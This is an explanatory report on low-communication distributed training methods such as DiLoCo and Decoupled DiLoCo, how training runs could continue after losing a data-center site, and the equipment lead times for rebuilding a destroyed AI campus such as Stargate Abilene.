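A model with a low pretraining loss may still respond poorly to fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues found that DiLoCo did lasting damage in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). They used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program for every stage of building a chatbot, to train a model with about 550 million parameters on eight GPUs. They compared conventional training, DiLoCo at every stage, and a hybrid that used DiLoCo for pretraining and conventional methods afterward.

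After fine-tuning, the conventional model answered 33 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The DiLoCo model scored 24.7 percent and the hybrid 24.5, about what guessing would get. On easy science questions, the conventional model scored 43.6 percent, the DiLoCo model 24.0 and the hybrid 24.7. Since conventional fine-tuning didn't bring the hybrid close to the conventional model's scores, Acker and colleagues concluded that the learners had drifted apart during pretraining in a way that averaging couldn't repair.

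However, their DiLoCo model was already considerably worse before fine-tuning, with a pretraining loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the conventional model's. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 with the same model size and number of learners. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data, and Acker and colleagues exchanged results every 100 steps instead of every 30. Still, poorly chosen settings could explain much of the damage. Acker and colleagues inferred the drift from loss curves and test scores and offered it as a hypothesis.

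Google's researchers replied in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained models with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, some conventionally and some with a newer version of DiLoCo, and then fine-tuned them. The DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, against 23.8 for the conventional one. It also did slightly better on multilingual questions and coding, but worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it scored 18.6 against 21.4. The researchers argue that DiLoCo has to match conventional training during pretraining, because fine-tuning won't close a gap left by pretraining.

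The reply shows that DiLoCo doesn't always ruin a model for fine-tuning, but not that the two methods are equally good. A second DiLoCo model, trained with simulated hardware failures, scored 28.7 on the mathematics test, so scores on that test can vary by several points between similar models. Both DiLoCo models scored lower on MMLU-Pro. Google also tested its own improved version of the method, so the results don't show how the original would have done at that size.

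### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that train models together over the internet. Community projects have far less computing power, but they are a harder test of low-communication training because their connections are slow and participants come and go.

The company Prime Intellect organized the first such run with 10 billion parameters. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* by Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), 30 contributors supplied computers in five countries on three continents. Up to 14 servers with eight H100 GPUs each took part at once, over connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes, then exchanged results compressed to eight bits per number. The GPUs spent 83 percent of the time computing when the servers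 were on several continents, and 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

Covenant AI later trained a much larger model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues called it the largest collaborative run of its kind to date in *Covenant-72B* (March 2026). At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with up to 20 in any one round, and each needed at least eight B200 GPUs. Participants could have rented servers in the same building, so these numbers don't show how many sites the run used.

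The participants trained alone for 20 minutes at a time and needed an average of 70 seconds for each exchange, so they spent about 94.5 percent of the time computing. They could do this with upload speeds of around 110 megabits per second because they used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Out of every 4,096 differences, each participant sends only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send all of them at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. The software saves the part it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small changes in a consistent direction eventually add up to something large enough to send.

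Lidin and colleagues compared their model with others, using the same tests for all of them:

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 |
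| Llama 2 | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than the two centrally trained models on MMLU and slightly lower on several other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning. After fine-tuning, its MMLU score was 67.4, nearly the same as K2's, which is further evidence against the lasting damage that Acker and colleagues reported. But the models differed in their data as well as their training methods. Covenant AI finished pretraining with higher-quality text, which may have helped considerably, since the paper on SparseLoCo lists an MMLU score of only 61.1 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and the best models in 2026 are much better.

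### Distance from the frontier

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B that comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as for INTELLECT-1. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI put the effective speed of Microsoft's Atlanta campus at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, the campus could do all of Covenant-72B's training computation in under half an hour.

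Training runs over the internet had been growing by a factor of about 20 per year, compared with five for frontier runs. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the organizers would need an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough for GPT-4 but not for current models. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year.

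This gap exists mainly because the volunteers have fewer chips, which would not be a problem for a government or large company. It could use the same algorithm to join four campuses with hundreds of thousands of accelerators each, over links thousands of times as fast as a participant's connection in Covenant-72B. It is less clear whether model quality would hold up, because the controlled comparisons with conventional training end at around 10 billion parameters and Covenant-72B has no conventionally trained counterpart. Frontier companies also have little reason to test this publicly. Epoch AI expects them to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers.

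### Reinforcement learning at many sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because the machines that generate the model's answers can use slightly old weights and they send back text and scores instead of gradients.

According to Epoch AI, the INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and was the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. The machines generating answers used four times as much computation as those updating the model, partly because the system discarded any group of answers to the same problem that all earned the same score. Such a group doesn't show which answers the model should favor, so the dispersed machines had to generate more answers to replace it.

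With that ratio, the trainer does only a fifth of the computation, but losing it would stop all learning until the project could start another. The owner could reserve chips for a replacement at a second site, or use DiLoCo to divide the trainer among several sites.

Training across several sites isn't yet the usual choice, even for companies that specialize in it. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, at a single location. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers understand reinforcement learning less well than pretraining, so predictions about how widely it can be distributed are uncertain.

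### Why one failure still stops the original method

In the original DiLoCo, the learners can't compute the average until they have received every difference. If a strike destroyed one of four sites in the middle of a round, the other three would finish their remaining steps and then wait indefinitely for its difference. With H = 100 and five-second steps, all training would stop within about eight minutes. A slow learner would also delay the others in every round.

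Streaming DiLoCo has the same weakness, and the run would usually stop sooner. With eight fragments and H = 100, an exchange is due every 12 or 13 steps. Overlapping lets the surviving learners continue for up to five more steps before they need the missing fragment, so they would stop after at most 18 steps, or about a minute and a half.

A strike that destroyed one site would erase very little training progress. Each surviving site would have the shared parameters from the last exchange, along with its own work since then. Only the destroyed site's contribution to the current round would be missing, but the software waits for that contribution.

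DiLoCo doesn't require every learner to take part in every exchange. In one of the 2023 experiments, Douillard, Feng and colleagues randomly discarded half of the differences, and each affected learner continued from its own parameters. Even when the learners trained on different kinds of text, perplexity was only 2.1 percent higher than with perfect communication.

Later systems were designed to keep training when participants dropped out. In INTELLECT-1, each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any server that had been silent for six seconds. If a server failed during an exchange, the others tried again without it. Covenant-72B usually had more participants than it needed, so it could quickly replace any that left. On average, 24 submitted results in each round and 17 were included. When participation was lower than planned, the team extended the training schedule.

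Neither system had to survive the loss of a large site. Each server in INTELLECT-1 was a small part of the run, but a failure during an exchange could still leave programs on the same machine with conflicting records of which servers remained. Adding a server paused the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes while the new server downloaded the model. Both runs also relied on shared services. INTELLECT-1 had a master database that tracked its members. Covenant-72B had a validator that chose which results to include, and its participants exchanged those results through storage provided by Cloudflare. Losing such a service without a backup would leave the surviving learners unable to combine their work, as would losing the controller in Google's Gemini runs.

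## Decoupled DiLoCo and training that continues when a site is lost

In April 2026, Google researchers introduced a version of DiLoCo that keeps training when a learner stops responding. Conventional training keeps the same parameters on every chip, so all the chips have to stop when one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system that lets the learners' parameters differ slightly so that the working learners can continue. The researchers designed it for chip failures rather than attacks, but a learner would also stop responding if its site were destroyed.

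### Learners and the syncer

Each learner is a conventional training job with its own copy of the model, share of the data and controller. A separate program, the syncer, holds the shared version of the parameters and the outer optimizer's running totals. Its arithmetic is simple enough to run on ordinary processors without accelerators.

As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange the model in fragments. The team used 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step, so each fragment's turn came every 24 steps. An exchange works like this:

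1. After each training step, every learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum.
3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for more learners to report. This extra time is the grace window.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, merges the copies, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result.
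5. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives.

The learners keep training throughout. Most of the experiments used a quorum of one, so the syncer could proceed with a report from a single learner.

The syncer has two training steps in which to complete an exchange. The time to spare is

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send).

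If each step takes five seconds, reaching the quorum takes one second, and merging and sending take three seconds, the slack is 2 × 5 − (1 + 3) = 6 seconds. The grace window uses only part of this slack and lasted at most one step in the experiments.

The team showed why the grace window matters by training a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, goodput was 84 percent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often merged only one learner at a time. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

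The syncer also has to decide how much each learner's copy should count. It uses the rule

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps),

where both numbers cover the period since the learner last received the fragment. Suppose a healthy learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Measured in millions of tokens, its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A learner running at half speed processes 12 million tokens in 12 steps, for a weight of 12 × 1 = 12. A learner that has lost half its chips but still completes 24 steps, each with half the text, has a weight of 12 × 0.5 = 6. A damaged site could therefore keep contributing, but its work might count for only a quarter as much as that of an intact site.

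With simple averaging, the size of the update changes with the number of learners. The differences from separate learners point in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the average of M of them is only about 1/√M as long as each one. If a run dropped from 16 learners to four, its updates would double in length. For most of the model, the team instead averages the lengths and the directions separately, which keeps the size of the update about the same for any number of learners. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5. The team wanted to avoid retuning the outer optimizer for each number of learners, but the change should also help a run that loses several at once.

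### A learner's failure and return

When a chip fails, its learner drops the slice containing that chip, pauses for tens of seconds to reorganize, and continues with a smaller batch. Only the affected learner pauses in Decoupled DiLoCo, whereas the whole cluster had to pause in Google's Gemini 2.5 run. The syncer gives that learner zero weight until it reports again. By then its parameters are slightly out of date, but ordinary exchanges replace them one fragment at a time, which takes two minutes for all 24 fragments if each step takes five seconds.

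A learner that has been away longer, or has restarted with nothing in memory, needs a fresh copy of the model. It gets one from a healthy learner:

1. The returning learner connects to the syncer and waits for the next fragment, which carries a timestamp.
2. It sends the timestamp to a healthy learner and requests a copy.
3. The healthy learner trains until it has received the fragment with that timestamp. It then sends its parameters and inner optimizer state.
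4. During the transfer, the returning learner stores every new fragment from the syncer. When the copy is complete, it applies the stored fragments and starts training.

Because the healthy learner waits for the right timestamp, its copy includes every update that the returning learner missed before it began storing fragments.

The copy is as large as a full checkpoint, or about 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. The team allows at most 24 steps for the whole recovery, so that the copy isn't too old when the learner rejoins. With five-second steps, that limit is two minutes, and the link would have to carry 800 gigabits per second to meet it. On a slower link, the healthy learners might have to pause. The team writes that elastic data parallelism always has to pause during such a transfer.

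A destroyed site could be offline for months, but a newly built one could join the run in the same way. It would not need a checkpoint as long as one learner had survived. It could also use a different type of chip, since the team has trained one model on two types of TPU.

### Keeping snapshots consistent

The owner would still need checkpoints in case the syncer or all the learners were lost. Saving a checkpoint is harder in Decoupled DiLoCo than in synchronous training, where all the chips finish the same step together. The learners may be at different steps, and some of their messages may still be on the way to the syncer.

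Suppose the syncer saves its state at step 10,000 while a message from learner B is still in transit. B then saves its state, which records the message as sent. If the run restarted from these two files, the syncer would wait for a message that B would not resend. If every program saved on its own schedule, engineers might have to go back through older and older files to find a consistent set, and in the worst case they would have to restart the run from the beginning.

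The team solves this with a version of the Chandy-Lamport algorithm, a 1985 method for recording the state of a system whose parts run independently. The syncer saves its parameters and outer optimizer state at a chosen step, then continues working. Its next message to each learner includes a step count that serves as a marker. When a learner receives the marker, it saves its own parameters and inner optimizer state, then confirms this in its next message to the syncer. Until that confirmation arrives, the syncer adds any messages it receives from that learner to the snapshot. After a restart, it processes those messages as if they had just arrived.

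A failed learner can't confirm that it has saved, so the syncer completes the snapshot without it. After a restart, that learner copies its state from a healthy one. If a strike hit one site, the others could therefore still save a usable checkpoint, provided the syncer was still running. But each program saves to its own directory, so the owner would have to copy every part of the snapshot, including the syncer's, to another site.

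### Goodput with millions of simulated chips

The team tested the system by simulating hardware failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million chips. They assumed that each chip would fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million. A simulator produced a schedule of failures and recoveries, and real training runs on roughly a thousand chips followed it. When slices were missing in the simulation, the real run used a proportionally smaller batch.

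| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, no elasticity | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

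The table shows goodput, which counts missing chips as lost time. With eight learners and 1.2 million chips, at least one learner was training essentially all the time, but enough chips were missing on average to reduce goodput to 88 percent. In these results, a run with eight learners has roughly the same goodput as a single-learner run with an eighth as many chips.

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the figure for data parallelism without elasticity, which makes the new method look more than three times as productive. But Google had already used elastic training for Gemini 2.5, and that reached 58 percent in the same simulation. Compared with elastic training, Decoupled DiLoCo does about 52 percent more useful work at 1.2 million chips and 11 percent more at 150,000.

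Real hardware may also be more reliable than the simulated chips. Meta's cluster of about 98,000 GPUs had a failure every 18 minutes, or one per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 4 million chips to have failures as often as the simulated one, which had 1.2 million. So the advantage would probably be smaller in today's runs, although Meta's GPUs and Google's TPUs may fail at different rates.

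### Quality of the models

Decoupled DiLoCo produced models about as good as those from conventional training. The tests used models with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The conventional model, trained without failures, averaged 70.1 on text benchmarks and 58.7 on image benchmarks. A model trained by eight learners, with failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 and 58.6.

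The largest models compared had 9 billion parameters and trained on 141 billion tokens. At that size, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for conventional training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. It was also slightly behind on images at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters in that comparison. Longer training may close the gap, since a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its conventional counterpart after 26 billion tokens but slightly better after 1.3 trillion. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters, trained with simulated failures, matched conventional training on text and scored 54.3 on images, against 54.9.

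Using more learners improves goodput but can make the model worse. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, quality was about the same with two, four or eight learners, and slightly lower with 16. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce that drop in quality.

### Training across four American regions

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners across the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the sites communicated over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each step took about as long as it did with all eight learners in one data center, because the exchanges finished while the chips were computing.

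Douillard also reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived," because Google didn't try to provide more than the minimum bandwidth. A company planning a large conventional run would build faster links, as NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn showed. The experiment is better evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo can work over existing connections between distant data centers. Google reports the run's speed but not the quality of the finished model, and it doesn't report shutting down a region during the run.

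### Bandwidth for larger models

In the team's simulations, a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers would need 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, compared with 198 for conventional data parallelism. Both figures are for one-second steps, and the lower one is for learners that compress each number they exchange to four bits.

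The size of a fragment grows in proportion to the model, and longer steps leave more time to send it. With everything else unchanged, the required bandwidth in gigabits per second is about

0.84 × (parameters ÷ 5 billion) ÷ step time in seconds.

| Parameters | One-second steps | Five-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion (simulated by Google) | 0.84 Gbps | 0.17 Gbps |
| 405 billion (extrapolated) | 68 Gbps | 14 Gbps |
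| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 168 Gbps | 34 Gbps |
| 72 trillion (extrapolated) | 12,100 Gbps | 2,400 Gbps |

The first row comes from Google's simulations. The other rows assume that four-bit compression and exchanges every 24 steps would work as well for far larger models. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, four-bit compression raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but two-bit compression raised it by 32 percent, so there is little room to compress further. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation has to use all the parameters, not just the active ones.

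The number of sites matters much less. In the ring exchange that the team simulated, traffic on each link is proportional to 2 × (D − 1) ÷ D, where D is the number of data centers. That factor is 1.75 for eight data centers and 1.875 for 16, and it stays below 2 however many are added.

Even the 72-trillion-parameter model would need less than a quarter of the capacity of one fiber pair. But recovering a learner takes more bandwidth than ordinary training. If a trillion-parameter run had only the 34 gigabits per second it needed for exchanges, a 12-terabyte copy of the model state would take 47 minutes to arrive, longer than the two minutes allowed. A developer that expected to replace a lost site would need faster links or have to accept a pause when the replacement joined.

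### Losing one site

In the simulations, chips fail independently, and each failure takes one slice offline for a while. A strike would instead remove a large part of the run's chips at once, possibly for the rest of the run.

If a project had four equal sites with one learner each and lost one site, the other three would continue without a pause. The syncer would merge their fragments and give the missing learner a weight of zero. At five seconds per step, the project would lose about two minutes of one site's work. The team tested the loss of whole learners, and Douillard reports that training continued and the learners later rejoined. That supports the basic mechanism, but the team has not published a test in which a large learner is permanently lost partway through a run.

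The syncer ends the run after a fixed number of steps. If a site were lost, the steps would continue at the same pace, but each would cover a quarter less text, so without changes the run would finish on its original date with less training. To make up the difference, engineers would have to extend the remaining time by a third. They would also have to reassign the lost site's share of the data if they wanted the model to learn from it.

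The owner could place two or more learners at each site to reduce the effect of ordinary failures, but a strike on a site would remove all the learners there. Spreading a single learner over two sites would be worse, because the loss of either site could stop it.

### Losing several sites at once

With a quorum of one, training can continue with a single surviving learner. If seven of eight equal sites were lost, the run could go on at an eighth of its original capacity. With a quorum of four, the syncer would wait for the lost learners until engineers lowered the setting, while the surviving learner kept training alone.

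The experiment closest to losing a site used chips that were available only part of the time. Four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model throughout, and extra learners joined and left to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. In the most extreme version, the number of learners alternated between four and 16, so three quarters of them left each time the spare capacity ended. The resulting model scored about the same as one trained by only four learners, averaging 60.7 on text and 46.1 on images, compared with 60.6 and 46.2. Training took 38 percent less time.

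This result is encouraging because the method tolerated large, repeated changes in the number of learners. However, the experiment was designed to use spare capacity, and the original four learners never left, so it doesn't show what would happen if most of a frontier run's sites were lost permanently and without warning.

### Losing the links between sites

If an attacker cut one site's cables, the syncer would treat that site's learner as absent, but the learner would keep training. In Google's Gemini runs, by contrast, chips that lost contact with the controller would have sat idle.

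That isolated work would lose value as the site's model drifted from the others. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, small models lost only a little quality with 1,000 steps between exchanges. At five seconds per step, that is about 83 minutes. Frontier models might tolerate longer or shorter gaps, and many cable repairs would take longer in any case.

Reconnecting the site would also require care. If the syncer's fragments arrived first, they would overwrite the training the learner had done alone. If the syncer collected the learner's fragments first, the weighting rule could give them too much influence. After 240 steps in isolation, the learner would have ten times the weight of one that received each fragment every 24 steps. Engineers might prefer to discard the isolated work and send the site a fresh copy of the model.

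If every link between sites failed, each site would continue training from nearly the same starting point, but their models would diverge, leaving the project with several models instead of one. The team reports no experiment in which such links failed. A slow backup cable would prevent most of these problems.

### Losing the syncer

The syncer runs on ordinary processors partly because they fail less often than accelerators. That helps with everyday faults but does not protect the syncer from a strike on its building.

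The syncer has one part for each learner, and the parts combine their results in every exchange. When a learner fails, its part of the syncer keeps running so that the exchange can go ahead without the learner. But if the two were in the same building, one strike could destroy both, and the paper doesn't explain how the remaining parts would continue. It also doesn't specify where the syncer's parts were during the 12-billion-parameter run. A learner's site could therefore matter more to the run than its share of the chips suggests.

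If the whole syncer were lost, the learners would keep training, but nothing would combine their work. Engineers would have to start a new syncer before the models drifted too far apart, or return the run to the last snapshot. The team describes snapshots as the fallback for extreme failures, but reports no test of losing the syncer.

A project preparing for strikes on its data centers could place the syncer away from its training sites and keep a standby elsewhere. The standby could assemble all the shared parameters from the fragments sent to the learners over 24 steps. It would also need the outer optimizer's running totals and a reliable way to tell that the first syncer had failed. If both syncers ran at once, they could send conflicting updates. The software for switching between them would need its own tests.

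Researchers have also tested "gossip" variants of DiLoCo, in which learners mix their parameters with one another instead of all adopting an exact average. Missed messages then make the learners' parameters differ more but don't have to stop the run. These tests used models far smaller than frontier models.

### Use since April 2026

No developer appears to have announced a frontier model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo. In July, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described it as research into using idle computing capacity across Google's data centers. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training technically feasible even over the internet, which suggests that bandwidth is not the main obstacle for a large company.

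Google has commercial reasons to develop Decoupled DiLoCo further. Besides using idle chips, Google could combine old and new hardware in one run, which Douillard notes would help because new chips don't reach every data center at the same time. A company might therefore adopt the method without considering attacks, and would then have less reason to put the syncer at a separate site or practice losing a whole region.

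## Rebuilding a destroyed AI campus

Software can keep a training run going after the loss of a site, but the project regains full capacity only when it replaces the hardware. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how much there could be to replace. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the campus's eight buildings cost $31.2 billion and have 824 megawatts of computing equipment, with computing power equivalent to 1.02 million H100 GPUs. Including cooling, the campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts. Crusoe, a data center developer, built it for Oracle, which owns the chips that OpenAI uses.

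### What the owner would have to buy

Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 GPUs, so all eight would hold about 400,000 in roughly 5,600 racks. The table splits the total cost by the shares that Bernstein Research, an investment research firm, calculated for a typical AI data center. *Why Nvidia is worth 5 trillion* (2025) reports the share for GPUs, and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports most of the others.

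| Item | Quantity at Abilene | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, including their memory | 400,000 GPUs | $12 billion |
| Networking, other server parts, building shells and land | 5,600 racks, 8 buildings | $8 billion |
| Switchgear and other electrical and mechanical equipment | Not published | $4 billion |
| Generators and turbines | 10 gas turbines, 360 megawatts | $1.9 billion |
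| Transformers | 2 substations, 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt | $1.6 billion |
| Backup power supplies | Not published | $1.2 billion |
| Cooling | Enough for 824 megawatts of equipment | $1.2 billion |
| Storage | Not published | $0.3–0.5 billion |

The switchgear and networking costs are especially rough because they are what remains after subtracting the other items. Industry averages may also fit Abilene poorly. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported a price of $2,500 per kilowatt for American turbine orders. At that price, the campus's gas turbines would cost about $0.9 billion, half the amount in the table.

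Estimates of the total cost also vary. Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* suggests that data centers with newer chips will cost more.

A large technology company could afford any of these sums. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency, puts the leading cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $715 billion, about 23 times the cost of Abilene. Getting the equipment would be harder than paying for it.

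### Accelerators and memory

An AI accelerator combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Spencer and Singh report that packaging capacity limited production in 2025 and that memory then became the tighter constraint. They expect the memory shortage to last until at least late 2027.

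High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and newer accelerators need much more of it. Inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the IEA report, gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory.

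A war could make the shortage worse even if it damaged no chip factories. Chipmakers use helium to cool their equipment, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict damaged its production. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. They have kept operating by using stored helium and buying from other suppliers.

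Even so, the chips for one campus are a small part of world production. Spencer and Singh cite estimates that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers per year through 2027. Abilene's 824 megawatts would take 3.3 percent of that, or 12 days of production. A government that secured a quarter of the output could replace the chips in about seven weeks, not counting shipping and installation. An ordinary buyer waits much longer because other customers have already reserved the chips.

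### Large transformers

The transformers in a campus's substations reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level the site can distribute. Manufacturers design large transformers for a particular voltage, capacity and connection, and winding the copper coils takes skilled labor. The cores require grain-oriented electrical steel, which only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, produces, according to *Power Transformer Lead Times Hit Record Highs* (Garrett, 2026). Garrett also reports that demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid has risen 274 percent since 2019.

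Spencer and Singh put the average lead time for transformers at two to three years. An industry survey described in IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years for large transformers, twice as long as in 2021. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) gives the same maximum. Garrett gives averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type used at power plants, but the law firm Foley traces those figures to a survey from the second quarter of 2025.

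Older lead times suggest how much of this wait is spent in the queue. In 2010, American manufacturers took 5 to 12 months on average to deliver a transformer and foreign ones took 6 to 16, according to a US Department of Energy study cited in Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. A manufacturer might match those times today if it put one order ahead of all others and had the steel and a free production line.

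Transformer manufacturers have announced nearly $1.8 billion of investment in North American factories, according to Power Magazine. But the consultancy Wood Mackenzie still expects shortages of some smaller transformers, which data centers also use, to get worse.

### Gas turbines

The wait for large gas turbines can be even longer, around five years according to Spencer and Singh. In July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). At 20 gigawatts a year, the company would need almost six years to deliver the 116 gigawatts it had under contract, but it planned to raise annual production from that level to 30 gigawatts by 2030.

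The wait for a gas turbine from Siemens Energy was about three years, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). Turbine makers have been cautious about building factories for a boom that might not last. GE Vernova's chief executive said in 2026 that it was too early to predict orders for 2032.

Smaller turbines can arrive sooner. Those at Abilene include five that GE Vernova adapted from aircraft engines. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that the 360-megawatt gas plant there was built in 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026. Crusoe says the campus will draw mainly on the grid, so if it still had a grid connection, it could probably resume most of its work before replacing the turbines.

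Running the whole campus on gas would require much more equipment. Spencer and Singh estimate that a data center needs on-site generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. A 1.2-gigawatt campus would therefore need about 1.6 to 2.0 gigawatts of turbines.

### The grid connection

A grid operator has to study whether its lines and power plants can support a large new customer and which upgrades they would need. Spencer and Singh report waits of five to ten years in many places. In Texas, connection requests from large customers grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's highest demand ever was 85 gigawatts. Developers will abandon many of these projects, but the operator still has to process their requests.

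A campus rebuilt on the same land might keep its grid connection and avoid this queue, as long as the nearby lines and power plants still worked. Moving to a safer location could mean joining the queue again. The owner would therefore have a strong reason to rebuild at a site the enemy had already hit.

### The fastest known builds

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, according to a 2024 announcement by NVIDIA, which supplied the chips. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI saved time by using an empty appliance factory, and Epoch AI notes that it ran the first stage on off-grid power instead of waiting for a full grid connection. It also had the chips. Colossus started with 100,000 H100 GPUs, which is less computing power than one of Abilene's eight buildings has.

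Four months is therefore a lower bound for a first group of chips, when the owner already has a building, chips and portable generators. Crusoe started with open land at Abilene, and Epoch AI has estimated when each building began operating:

| Date | Months since land clearing began | Buildings in operation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 19 | 2 |
| May 2026 | 24 | 4 |
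| September 2026 | 27 | 6 |
| November 2026 | 29 | 8 |

If the campus were rebuilt at the same pace, the owner would have some of its capacity after 16 months and all of it after 29. Counting the partial capacity in between, the owner would lose the equivalent of about 24 months of the full campus's work.

The later dates in the table are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings were operating by late May 2026, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reported in June that they still weren't online. Building quickly also made the campus less reliable. During its first winter, it went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

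Crusoe began the eight Abilene buildings in stages. After a strike, the owner would already have designs and a prepared site, so it might rebuild all eight at once. If each building took 16 months, rebuilding the full campus could take 16 months instead of 29, but the project would need far more workers at the same time. Clearing wreckage, checking foundations and working under the threat of another attack would add delays.

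### What a government could speed up

The normal lead times apply to buyers who wait their turn. In an emergency, a government could buy or seize equipment already built for other buyers. The American president already has some of the necessary powers. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill defense orders before others.

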